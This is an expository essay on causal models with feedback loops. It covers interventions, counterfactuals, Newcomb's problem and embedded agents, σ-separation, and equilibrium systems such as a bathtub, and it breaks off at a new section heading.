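# Causal loops and counterfactuals for agents that are part of the world they model

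## Causal models, interventions and Newcomb's problem

A causal model is a mathematical description of which things in a system depend on which others, and it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed early versions in the 1920s, economists and electrical engineers developed their own in the following decades, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave the models the general form that statisticians and philosophers now use. Most of the theory assumes that causes never run in a circle, so if a spark lights a flame, the flame does not also produce the spark, even indirectly.

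Many systems break that assumption. In a market, price affects how much farmers plant, and how much they plant affects the price. A causal loop is a chain of causal dependence that returns to the variable it started from. Loops also seem to appear when the system contains someone making a decision. When a person chooses by forecasting the results of the choice, those results, or at least the forecast of them, influence the act that causes them. And if someone else has already predicted the choice correctly, a fact about the past matches a decision that nobody has made yet. The subject here is whether these are real loops and, if they are, what "what would happen if" means. The loop-free theory comes first because every proposal for handling loops either extends it or is an attempt to return to it.

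### Equations and graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value from its direct causes and background inputs. The background inputs represent everything the model doesn't explain, and a probability distribution over them represents uncertainty about their values. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, write the whole system as x = f(x, e), where x lists the variables the model explains and e lists the background inputs. A solution, or fixed point, is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations.

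The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

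Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction. Causes are on the right and the effect is on the left, so we can't rearrange the last line into an equation for the flame. The graph of a model has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. The graph is acyclic if following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

If the graph is acyclic and the background inputs are independent of one another, a test called d-separation shows which variables must be statistically independent given the values of certain others. A set S separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. S blocks a path if the path contains a variable in S where its two arrows do not meet head to head, or a variable where they do meet head to head and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is in S.

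### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose someone performs do(Flame = 1) by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the change travels only along arrows leading out of the flame. Observing a low flame gives some reason to think that the gas is low, but setting the flame with kerosene gives none.

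A counterfactual asks for more than an intervention does, since it concerns a particular case in which certain things have already happened. Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps: infer the background inputs from what one observed, replace the equation for the variable in question, and recompute everything else with the inputs held fixed. Take three variables with the equations

- X = U₁
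- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

and the observation X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 2, which comes from a worked example in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022). What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

1. The observed values fix the inputs: U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1.
2. The equation for Y gives way to Y = 3.
3. With the same inputs, X is still 1, and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The order of the steps matters because one has to draw conclusions about the actual world from the evidence before changing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two questions about a patient who did not recover. If doctors gave her the drug and she did not recover, the probability that she recovered given the drug is trivially zero. If all one knows is that she did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered with the drug is harder to work out, because her failure to recover is evidence about whether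 she had the drug and how strong her immune system is.

The procedure also rules out what philosophers call backtracking counterfactuals, which reason from a supposed effect back to its cause. These are common in ordinary speech, as in "If the meat had been rare, the flame would have been low." In a structural model this sentence is false, because replacing the equation for the meat does not change the flame. Ruling out such counterfactuals matters far more for predictors than for grills.

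### What the absence of loops buys

In an acyclic model, one can list the variables so that each comes after all its causes. The first depends only on background inputs, so the inputs determine its value. The next depends only on the inputs and perhaps the first variable, so its value is determined too, and so on down the list. No equations have to be solved simultaneously, and the model has exactly one solution for each setting of the inputs. A probability distribution over the inputs therefore determines exactly one distribution over the other variables.

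An intervention on an acyclic causal model replaces an equation with a constant, which removes arrows from the graph and never adds any. The variables can therefore still be solved in the same order, and the altered model again has exactly one solution. This means every question of the form "what if X had been x?" has one answer, including questions that nobody had in mind when writing the model. If the graph has a loop, no variable in the loop can be solved first, and the model may have several solutions or none.

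### Choosing as intervening

Causal models enter decision theory through the suggestion that an agent should treat her own act as an intervention. Under the corresponding rule, causal decision theory, she chooses the act a with the highest expected utility given do(A = a), so she weighs what the act brings about. Under the rival rule, evidential decision theory, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility given the observation A = a, so she also treats the act as evidence about things it does not affect.

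The two differ in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, but she cannot detect it. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and to give her migraines, but the bananas themselves are harmless. When she has the deficiency, the probability that she eats a banana is 0.9, and so is the probability that she gets a migraine. When she doesn't have it, both probabilities are 0.1. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20.

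The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't. The evidential values are therefore roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so an evidential reasoner abstains. But do(banana) cuts the arrow from the deficiency to the eating, and the probability of a migraine is then 0.26 either way. The causal values are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so a causal reasoner eats the banana, and most people agree with that choice here.

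However, the encyclopedia also notes that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she should no longer believe that the deficiency influences what she eats. Her own model then has no arrow from the deficiency to her eating, so eating a banana is no evidence about whether she has the deficiency, and the two theories agree. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a deliberating agent may regard her act as coming from outside the system.

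For many agents, that belief is doubtful. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and can treat the game as a function from his button presses to what appears on the screen. Emmy is inside her environment. She is smaller than it, is made of the same stuff, has no clean boundary through which her inputs and outputs pass, and can reason about herself. She is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the environment she reasons about, so her model covers her own choice. Alexei can compare outcomes by imagining different inputs. Emmy takes only one action, and Demski and Garrabrant write that which one she takes "is just another fact about the environment". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a more recent mathematical treatment, starts from agents that forecast their own actions along with everything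 else they expect to perceive.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would one-box. Nothing can change the contents now.

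| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential reasoning treats the choice as news about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

So she should take one box. Causal reasoning starts from the fact that her choice does not affect the contents. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p.

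Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that evidential and causal decision theory conflict once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. They conflict only if the accuracy figure still holds for the agent given everything else she knows when she decides. Neal analyzes a story in which a contestant is a philosophy student, knows that the predictor asked her only about this, and knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential reasoner would also take both boxes.

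Newcomb's problem contains no causal loop when it is written as a structural causal model. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses A for the act and Y for the prediction, with 0 for one box and 1 for two. With the usual sums, the payoff is 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y). The act and the prediction both depend on facts about the agent that the predictor can detect. There is no arrow from A to Y, because the prediction comes first, and none from Y to A, because the agent does not know the prediction.

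Suppose an agent two-boxed, found the opaque box empty, and wonders what would have happened had she taken one box. Following the three steps, we infer from the empty box that the predictor expected two-boxing, set A to 0, and recompute the outcome. We find that she would have gone home with nothing. One-boxers want to tell her, "if you had taken one box, you would have been a millionaire", but this is a backtracking counterfactual. To make it true, we have to reason from the supposed act back to the kind of person who would do it, and from there forward to the prediction.

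Neal notes that 57 years of argument have produced no consensus on whether that kind of reasoning is legitimate here. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that agents who reason causally are predictable and typically leave with $1,000. They treat the choice as the output of a computation and hold that an accurate prediction depends on that choice in some sense, much as two working calculators must agree on a sum. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. Neal sides with two-boxing whenever the predictor works from statistical patterns, as any predictor we could build today would have to. But Neal also argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that an agent could not then tell whether she was the person at the boxes or the simulation whose answer decides how to fill them. In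 that case her choice may well cause the contents, and causal reasoning also favours taking one box. The verdict therefore depends on how the prediction is made, which cannot be determined from the 99% figure alone.

### Three sources of apparent loops

Causal loops can arise between ordinary variables, without an agent who reasons about anything. For example, price and supply each appear in the other's equation, so the graph contains a cycle. A loop can also exist without appearing in the graph. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) points out that the three-step procedure assumes that the variables in a model never affect its background inputs, and that no model of supply and demand could include everything that both affects them and responds to them. The graph may then be acyclic even though a loop runs through the background inputs, and holding those inputs fixed gives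 the wrong counterfactual.

A choice that depends on a model of its own effects looks circular because the consequences seem to come both before the act, as the reason for it, and after it, as its result. *Saving Time* (2021), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes an abstract model of the consequences, which comes before the choice, from the physical consequences, which come after. Sjölander finds the same "touch of circularity" in evidential decision theory. If agents have correct beliefs, each picks the act with the highest expected utility among people who perform it, yet that average does not exist until people have acted. Sjölander answers that the model is in the agent's mind beforehand and causes the act, and reality may later match it. This removes the circularity in time, but a correct model must still fit the behaviour it produces, which again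 requires a fixed point.

Sjölander's graph contains no circle when someone predicts an agent's choice from earlier facts about the agent. A circle appears if we assume both that the prediction would have been different had the choice been different, and that the agent chooses based on what the predictor has probably done. An observer can predict a creature that acts purely on reflex, while an agent who plans has to consult a forecast of her own acts even if nobody is predicting her. An embedded agent facing Newcomb's predictor has to deal with both being predicted and forecasting her own acts, because her model of the world includes a predictor whose model includes her.

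## What a loop does to a causal model

Two variables that take only the values 0 and 1 are enough to show how equations in a circle can have several solutions or none:

- X = Y and Y = X. Both variables can be 0, or both can be 1. There are two solutions, and nothing in the model favours either.
- X = Y and Y = 1 − X. If X is 0, then Y is 1, so X has to be 1. If X is 1, then Y is 0, so X has to be 0. There is no solution.

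The second result depends on which values the variables can take. If X and Y could be any number from 0 to 1, both could be 1/2, which is why randomising can restore a solution.

A causal model with a loop can still have exactly one solution, with or without an intervention. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) gives the example X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable is −1, 0 or 1. Without an intervention, the only solution is X = Y = 0. If an intervention sets one variable, the other variable's equation still holds and determines its value.

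Some causal models have a solution until someone intervenes. One example adds a switch A to the two binary variables, with X = A(1 − Y) and Y = X. When A is 0, X and Y are both 0, and the loop in the graph has no effect. After do(A = 1), the equations become X = 1 − Y and Y = X, which have no solution. The question "what would X have been, had A been 1?" therefore has no answer, even though the actual situation is consistent.

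An intervention inside a loop can do the same. Bongers and colleagues give a linear example in their 2016 paper:

- X₁ = X₂ + U₁
- X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + U₂
- X₃ = −X₁ + U₃

These equations have one solution for any inputs, and in it X₃ = −(U₁ + U₂). After do(X₃ = 1), the first two equations can both hold only if U₁ + U₂ = −1, in which case X₃ would have been 1 without the intervention. This has probability zero if the inputs are normally distributed. Adding a second intervention, do(X₂ = 1), breaks the remaining loop between X₁ and X₂, and a solution exists again.

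### Cutting a loop and pushing it

Even when every intervention has a result, we have to say which kind of change we mean if the model contains a loop. For example, if X = 0.5Y + U₁ and Y = 0.5X + U₂, with U₁ = U₂ = 1, the solution is X = Y = 2.

The intervention do(X = 4) removes the equation for X. Y then no longer influences X, so we can calculate Y without the loop: Y = 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3.

Suppose instead that U₁ rises by 1. X rises by 1 at first, which raises Y by 0.5, which raises X by another 0.25, and so on. The total rise in X is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and Y rises by half as much, 2/3. If the two coefficients are a and b, the total rise in X is 1/(1 − ab) times the rise in U₁.

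The two kinds of change agree about how Y depends on X. Raising U₁ by 1.5 pushes X to 4 and brings Y to 3, the same value Y takes after do(X = 4). The changes differ in the size of the push needed and in how X and Y respond to later changes. If U₂ then rises by 1, Y rises by 1 and X stays at 4 in the model where do(X = 4) has cut the loop. In the model with the loop intact, Y rises by 4/3 and X by 2/3. A government fixing a price is closer to do(X = 4), while a government adding a subsidy is closer to raising U₁.

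### Simple models

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, work out which looped models keep the good behaviour of loop-free ones. They use three conditions of increasing strength:

- A model is solvable if its equations have at least one solution for almost every setting of the background inputs. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.
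- A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a subset of its variables if the equations for that subset have exactly one solution, for almost every setting of the inputs and for every setting of the variables outside the subset.
- A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset.

The last condition matters because an intervention on some variables leaves the equations for the others in place and holds the chosen variables at values that may never occur naturally. A model is simple when the remaining equations have exactly one solution after any such intervention. All loop-free models are simple. The linear loop above is also simple, because its two coefficients don't multiply to 1. The example with X₁, X₂ and X₃ is not simple, because the equations for X₁ and X₂ alone usually have no solution once X₃ is fixed. The switch example isn't simple either, since the equations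 for X and Y have no solution at A = 1.

A simple model has exactly one distribution over its variables without intervention, one after each intervention, and one for each counterfactual. Pearl's three steps (infer the inputs, replace the equation, recompute) therefore still work, except that the last step now means solving equations together. Intervening on a simple model yields another simple model. One can also hide any group of variables by replacing it with a function from its outside causes to its values, without changing any conclusion about the other variables.

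Simplicity also keeps the arrows meaningful. Bongers and colleagues construct a model without it in which an intervention affects a variable that is not downstream of it:

- X₁ equals its background input.
- X₂ = 1 if X₃ = X₁, and otherwise X₂ = X₂ + 1.
- X₃ = X₃.
- X₄ = X₃.

Any value of X₃ satisfies the third equation. But no number equals itself plus one, so the second equation can hold only if X₃ = X₁. So do(X₁ = 5) makes X₄ equal to 5, even though no chain of arrows leads from X₁ to X₄. Similarly, in the switch example, anyone who assumes that the equations have a solution can deduce that A is 0, although no arrow leads into A. If we insist that a loop must be consistent, we can draw conclusions about its causes that the causal story does not support.

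None of this requires a view about what the equations describe. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) adopts the usual reading, that the equations describe the state a feedback system settles into, not how it gets there.

### Why d-separation gives way to σ-separation

Loops also affect what a graph implies about statistics. In the 1990s Peter Spirtes found looped models in which d-separation, the graphical test for independence, gives the wrong answer. An example in the *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables"* has four independent inputs and the equations

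- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = U₂
- X₃ = X₁X₄ + U₃
- X₄ = X₂X₃ + U₄

Every path from X₁ to X₂ runs through the loop between X₃ and X₄. On each path, one of those two variables has arrows that do not meet head to head. By the rule of d-separation, X₁ and X₂ should therefore be independent once we know X₃ and X₄, but they are still dependent.

The formula for the joint probability density shows why. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of methods for learning causal structure from data, notes that when there is feedback, the product of the input densities must also be multiplied by a factor for how much the loop stretches or squeezes the inputs in mapping them to the outcome. Here that factor is |1 − X₁X₂|. With X₃ and X₄ known, every other factor involves X₁ alone or X₂ alone, but this one involves both, so learning X₁ still changes the probabilities for X₂. In a linear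 model the corresponding factor is a constant, so it doesn't create this dependence.

(The supplement describes this example as simple, which is slightly wrong. After setting both X₁ and X₂ to 1, the last two equations almost never have a solution. Restricting X₁ and X₂ to values between −1/2 and 1/2 fixes this, and the argument still goes through.)

The replacement, σ-separation, comes from Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij. Two variables are in the same loop if one can follow arrows from each to the other. σ-separation changes one of d-separation's rules for when a set S of variables blocks a path. If the path's arrows do not meet head to head at a variable in S, that variable blocks the path only if it has an arrow along the path to a neighbour outside its own loop.

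In the example, X₃ no longer blocks the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, because its arrow on that path points to X₄, which is in the same loop. The graph therefore no longer implies that X₁ and X₂ are independent. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) notes that without loops, the extra condition is always satisfied and the two tests agree.

Simple models always have the independences that σ-separation implies, but σ-separation implies fewer of them than d-separation does, so a looped graph gives fewer testable predictions. Bongers and colleagues list the looped models for which d-separation still works, including linear models in which every equation has its own source of continuous noise, and discrete models that meet a further condition on unique solutions. Pearl and Rina Dechter had published a theorem for the discrete case without that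 condition, but the statistician Radford Neal found a counterexample.

Much of the standard theory still works when σ-separation replaces d-separation. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for turning a question about interventions into one that can be answered from observational data, and each rule requires a d-separation condition. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs* (2025) recounts Forré and Mooij's result that, with σ-separation instead, the rules hold for a broad class of models with loops.

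### Estimating effects when there is feedback

Whether one can measure an effect depends a great deal on whether it lies inside the loop. Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026), in *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, treat the easier case. Their example is a cancer treatment. Patients' lifestyle affects their health, health affects their income and employment, and these in turn affect lifestyle. All three may influence who gets treated and who recovers, but the treatment and the recovery are not part of the circle. If Z is a set of background characteristics that the treatment does not affect, and Z σ-blocks every path that enters the treatment through an arrow pointing into it, then the usual adjustment formula holds:

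P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

Adjusting for a set of characteristics Z means comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same characteristics, then averaging over the population. Garcez Vicente and colleagues prove that an existing method for finding a suitable Z from data works even if the characteristics form loops, so the analyst doesn't need to know whether they do. The proof assumes a simple model, data with no independences beyond those that σ-separation implies, and a treatment that affects nothing in the model except possibly the outcome.

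Ordinary regression gives wrong estimates of causal effects inside a loop. Suppose U₁ and U₂ in the linear loop are independent and have equal variance. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.8, but the effect of X on Y is 0.5. Ni traces the error to the return path. U₂ raises Y, which raises X, so X is correlated with U₂, and the regression slope equals the effect only when the two are uncorrelated.

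A deeper ambiguity is that different loops can fit the same observations. Solving the first equation for Y and the second for X turns the loop into X = 2Y − 2U₂ and Y = 2X − 2U₁, which has exactly the same solutions. But with both inputs at 1, do(X = 4) now gives Y = 6 instead of 3. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell which system is right from any number of observations of X and Y alone.

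*Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* (2026) addresses this problem for two traits that may affect each other, using genetic variants as outside sources of variation. It assumes that the two effects multiply to less than 1 in absolute value, so that successive rounds of feedback die away. In our example, the original effects multiply to 0.25 and the rearranged ones to 4, so the assumption selects the original. The assumption is reasonable for traits that have settled down, but it is about a process and has to be added to the equations.

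Another remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects X and reaches Y only through X. The earlier push on U₁ worked like an instrument. It raised X by 4/3 and Y by 2/3, and dividing Y's increase by X's gives 0.5, the correct effect. Ni reviews how many instruments one needs. If the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, it is enough for every loop to contain one variable with a known instrument of its own. If the noise terms are normal and possibly correlated, the corresponding result requires an instrument for every variable. Experiments also help, because fixing X by hand removes the return path and lets one measure the effect directly.

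### What "would" means with several solutions or none

So far a counterfactual has had a meaning only when the altered model has exactly one solution. Halpern's paper covers the other cases as well. It distinguishes three classes of models, each containing the one before:

- models without loops;
- models in which the equations have exactly one solution after every intervention and for every setting of the inputs;
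- all models, including those with several solutions or none.

For the widest class, Halpern counts "if Y were y, X would be x" as true when X = x in every solution of the altered equations. A weaker "might" version is true when X = x in at least one solution. For a variable with values 0 and 1, these definitions give the following verdicts.

| Solutions after the intervention | X would be 0 | X would be 1 | X might be 0 | X might be 1 |
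|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with X = 0 | true | false | true | false |
| Two, with X = 0 and X = 1 | false | false | true | true |
| None | true | true | false | false |

The bottom row applies to the switch example, where setting A to 1 leaves no solution. "Had A been 1, X would have been 0" and "had A been 1, X would have been 1" are both true, but only because there is no solution to contradict them. This is logically consistent but useless for making decisions, since an act with no solution would have every consequence at once, good and bad.

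Halpern also states the laws that counterfactuals obey. Apart from ordinary logic, there are six:

- *Equality*: X would not have two different values.
- *Definiteness*: X would have one of its possible values.
- *Composition*: if W would be w anyway, then also setting W to w changes nothing else.
- *Effectiveness*: if someone sets X to x, then X is x.
- *Reversibility*: if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y is y without either being set.
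- *Recursiveness*: if X affects Y, perhaps through a chain of other variables, then Y does not affect X.

Loop-free models obey all six axioms. Models with unique solutions obey the first five, but those with loops violate the sixth. When a model has no solutions, equality fails because "X would be 0" and "X would be 1" are both true. When it has two, definiteness can fail because neither statement is true, even though "X would be 0 or 1" is. Reversibility can also fail when there are two solutions. If X = Y and Y = X, setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but it doesn't follow that both are 1 without that intervention.

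### Loops and the closest possible world

Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, an approach Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On Lewis's account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in all those closest to ours. If this account agreed with structural models, it might also give counterfactuals a meaning where the equations don't.

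David Galles and Judea Pearl argued in 1998 that the structural approach adds no restrictions beyond Lewis's for loop-free models. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, finds that this is right in a limited sense. Loop-free causal models correspond exactly to a particular subclass of Lewis's structures, as long as the "if" part of a counterfactual contains no "or". Once loops are allowed, the correspondence fails in both directions, even if every intervention has a unique result.

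Reversibility holds in these causal models but not in Lewis's account. Suppose a match is unlit and nobody struck it. Lewis's account allows both that the match would have lit if someone had struck it and that someone would have struck it if it had lit. In a structural model with unique solutions, these two statements together imply that the match is lit, so at least one must be false. In the usual model, the second is false because it backtracks from effect to cause.

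A small model shows the failure in the other direction. Let X = Z(1 − Y), Y = X(1 − Z) and Z = Y(1 − X), with each variable 0 or 1. There is one solution after every possible intervention, including these:

| Intervention | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(X = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| do(Y = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(Z = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No ranking of worlds by closeness can reproduce this table. Consider the worlds where at least one of X, Y and Z is 1, and suppose that X is 1 in a closest one. That world is also a closest world with X = 1, so by the second row Y is 1 and Z is 0. But it is then also a closest world with Y = 1, so by the third row Z is 1, a contradiction. The same argument gives a contradiction if Y or Z is 1 instead.

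The argument depends on the phrase "at least one of the three". Lewis can ask what would be the case if X or Y or Z were 1, but do() has no obvious meaning for an "or", because an "or" doesn't specify which equation to replace. Galles and Pearl had set aside the laws about "or" as irrelevant to a language that lacks it. Halpern shows that this was a mistake, because proving a statement without "or" may require one of those laws. For looped systems we therefore have to choose between the two accounts, and we can't treat "the closest world" as a neutral substitute when the equations cause problems.

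### A condition that keeps counterfactuals unique

*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) provides a test for simplicity that doesn't involve checking every subset of variables, and extends the guarantee beyond do(). A shift-scale intervention replaces the equation X = f(…) with X = a·f(…) + b. It can represent a policy such as "everyone gets 20% less of the drug" or "everyone gets 5 units more", under which each person's dose still depends on its usual causes. Setting a = 0 gives do(X = b), and a = 1 gives a pure shift, like the push on U₁.

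Their condition is that the equations form a contraction. For some fixed number κ below 1, all settings x and y of the variables, and all inputs e,

‖f(x, e) − f(y, e)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖.

If we put two different settings of the variables into the right-hand sides of the equations, the results must be closer together than the settings were. The equations then have at most one solution. Putting a solution in gives the same solution back, so the distance between two different solutions would have to both shrink and stay the same. A solution also exists, because if we keep putting the results back into the equations, the values converge to one from any starting point. The same reasoning applies to any subset of the variables with the rest held fixed, so the model is simple. Under this condition, Saha and colleagues prove that counterfactuals remain unique under any shift-scale intervention whose scale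 factors are between −1 and 1.

Their worked example links a household's consumption C and income I:

- C = 0.5I + 1 + E₁
- I = 0.4C + 0.5 + E₂

A reform multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and then adds 1. A household actually had C = 2 and I = 1. What would its C and I have been under the reform?

1. The observed values give E₁ = 0.5 and E₂ = −0.3.
2. The income equation becomes I = 0.8(0.4C + 0.5 + E₂) + 1.
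3. Solving both equations with the same E₁ and E₂ gives an income of about 1.95 and consumption of about 2.48.

Without the limit on the scale factors, scaling an equation can leave a loop with no solution. In the loop X = 0.5Y + U₁ and Y = 0.5X + U₂, κ is 0.5. Multiplying the right-hand side of the first equation by 4 gives X = 2Y + 4U₁. The product of the two coefficients is then 1, and the loop has no solution when U₁ and U₂ are both 1. For factors above 1, the proof still works if the largest factor times κ is below 1.

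The condition excludes many well-behaved models. Even the loop-free equation Y = 5X violates it, because Y changes by more than X does. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that it has to hold over the entire range of the variables, and that many realistic feedback systems violate it somewhere in that range while still having a single equilibrium. The condition is also hard to verify for a simulator whose equations one cannot inspect.

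The condition is far more restrictive for yes-or-no variables. Changing one of them moves the setting by a distance of 1, so to meet the condition, the results must differ by less than 1. Because the results are also made up of zeros and ones, they must be identical. A model with only yes-or-no variables therefore satisfies the condition only if none of them depends on any other, so the theorem does not help with a choice between one box and two.

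## Loops that summarise a process in time

A common reply to these difficulties is that the loops are not real. Price and planting affect each other only over time. This year's price affects next year's harvest, which affects next year's price, and nothing affects its own past. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) assume that causes always precede their effects, and conclude that a causal graph must be acyclic. They studied the software that places ads on Bing's search results pages. The ads on one page affect what a user clicks, and both affect what the user wants from the next search. Bottou and colleagues therefore draw one copy of the graph for each page, with arrows from the ads and clicks on one page to the user's intentions on the next.

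### Giving each variable a date

The loop X = 0.5Y + U₁ and Y = 0.5X + U₂ can be unrolled in the same way, by replacing each variable with a series of dated copies:

- Xₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + U₁
- Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Xₜ + U₂

Every arrow now leads from one date to the next, so the graph has no loop and the ordinary theory applies. If both inputs are 1 and both variables start at 0, each variable then takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, the solution of the original loop.

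Interventions now need dates too. Suppose X and Y have both reached 2 and someone sets X to 4 on a single date. Y is 3 on the next date, X is 2.5 on the date after that, and the disturbance keeps halving as both return towards 2. If someone instead holds X at 4 on every date, Y moves to 3 and stays there. This matches the result of do(X = 4) in the original loop, so an intervention in the undated model corresponds to a permanent one in the dated model.

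Dating the variables also clears up some of the puzzles in the previous section. The rearranged loop, X = 2Y − 2U₂ and Y = 2X − 2U₁, fits the same observations as the original. But a small departure from 2 halves at each step in the original and doubles in the rearranged version, so the rearranged system would never settle at 2. With yes-or-no variables, the loop X = Y and Y = X has two solutions, and the starting values can determine which one holds. A system that starts with both variables at 0 stays there, and so does one that starts with both at 1.

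The loop X = Y and Y = 1 − X has no solution, but its dated version does. Starting from X = 0 and Y = 0, the pair (X, Y) goes through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), then returns to (0, 0) and repeats. We can read X as a forecast that copies the latest act, and Y as an act that does the opposite of the latest forecast. The forecast then matches the act on only half of the dates. If we require it to match on every date, the equations again have no solution. Unrolling the loop therefore doesn't by itself solve problems about accurate predictors.

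### Getting the loop back from differential equations

In continuous time, we can let each variable move towards the value that its old equation gives:

- dX/dt = 0.5Y + U₁ − X
- dY/dt = 0.5X + U₂ − Y

At equilibrium both rates of change are zero, which gives back the original loop. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, work out when the equilibria of such a system form a structural causal model. Their construction suits systems that settle at the same point wherever they start. In such systems, holding a variable constant and letting the rest settle has the same result as replacing that variable's equation in the causal model.

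They also point out that different dynamics can give identical causal models. For example, the equilibrium would be the same if X moved ten times as fast. The loop leaves out how long anything takes and what happens on the way, which may not matter if you only want to know the eventual effect of a permanent change. But for some systems the loop is misleading even about eventual effects.

### The bathtub

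Iwasaki and Simon introduced the standard example, a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain, in 1994. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, analyze it in detail. Let I be the inflow, K the size of the drain, g the strength of gravity, D the water level, P the pressure at the drain and O the outflow. In suitable units:

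- The level rises when I is greater than O and falls when it is less.
- The pressure moves quickly towards gD.
- The outflow moves quickly towards KP.

From moment to moment, the level affects the pressure, the pressure affects the outflow, and the outflow affects the level. At equilibrium nothing changes any more, which gives three equations:

- Balance: O = I
- Pressure: P = gD
- Drain: O = KP

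If the inflow is 12 and K and g are both 2, the outflow is 12, the pressure 6 and the level 3. Now suppose someone doubles the size of the drain. The outflow climbs above 12 at first, so the level falls, and with it the pressure, until the outflow is back at 12. The equilibrium values after this and two other changes are:

| Change | Level | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 12 |
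| Inflow doubles to 24 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Drain size doubles to 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Gravity doubles to 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 12 |

The moment-by-moment arrows lead from each of these changes to all three variables, because the three lie on one loop. Yet at equilibrium the drain size has no effect on the outflow, and gravity affects only the level. This is because the level rises or falls until outflow equals inflow, whatever the drain size or the strength of gravity.

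Economies can also compensate for a change. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (Besserve and Schölkopf, 2021) discusses the rebound effect, in which more efficient use of energy makes goods cheaper, so people buy more of them and total energy use may rise. The graph alone does not show the outcome, so we have to calculate the new equilibrium.

Some interventions on the bathtub leave no equilibrium. Suppose someone fits a pump to the drain that removes exactly 10 units of water, while the tap still supplies 12. The level rises steadily without limit (in a real tub, until water spills over the rim and different equations apply). The equilibrium equations have no solution, because the balance equation requires an outflow of 12 and the pump fixes it at 10. If the pump removes 12 instead, the level stays where it was, and any level satisfies the equations.

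### Simon's causal ordering

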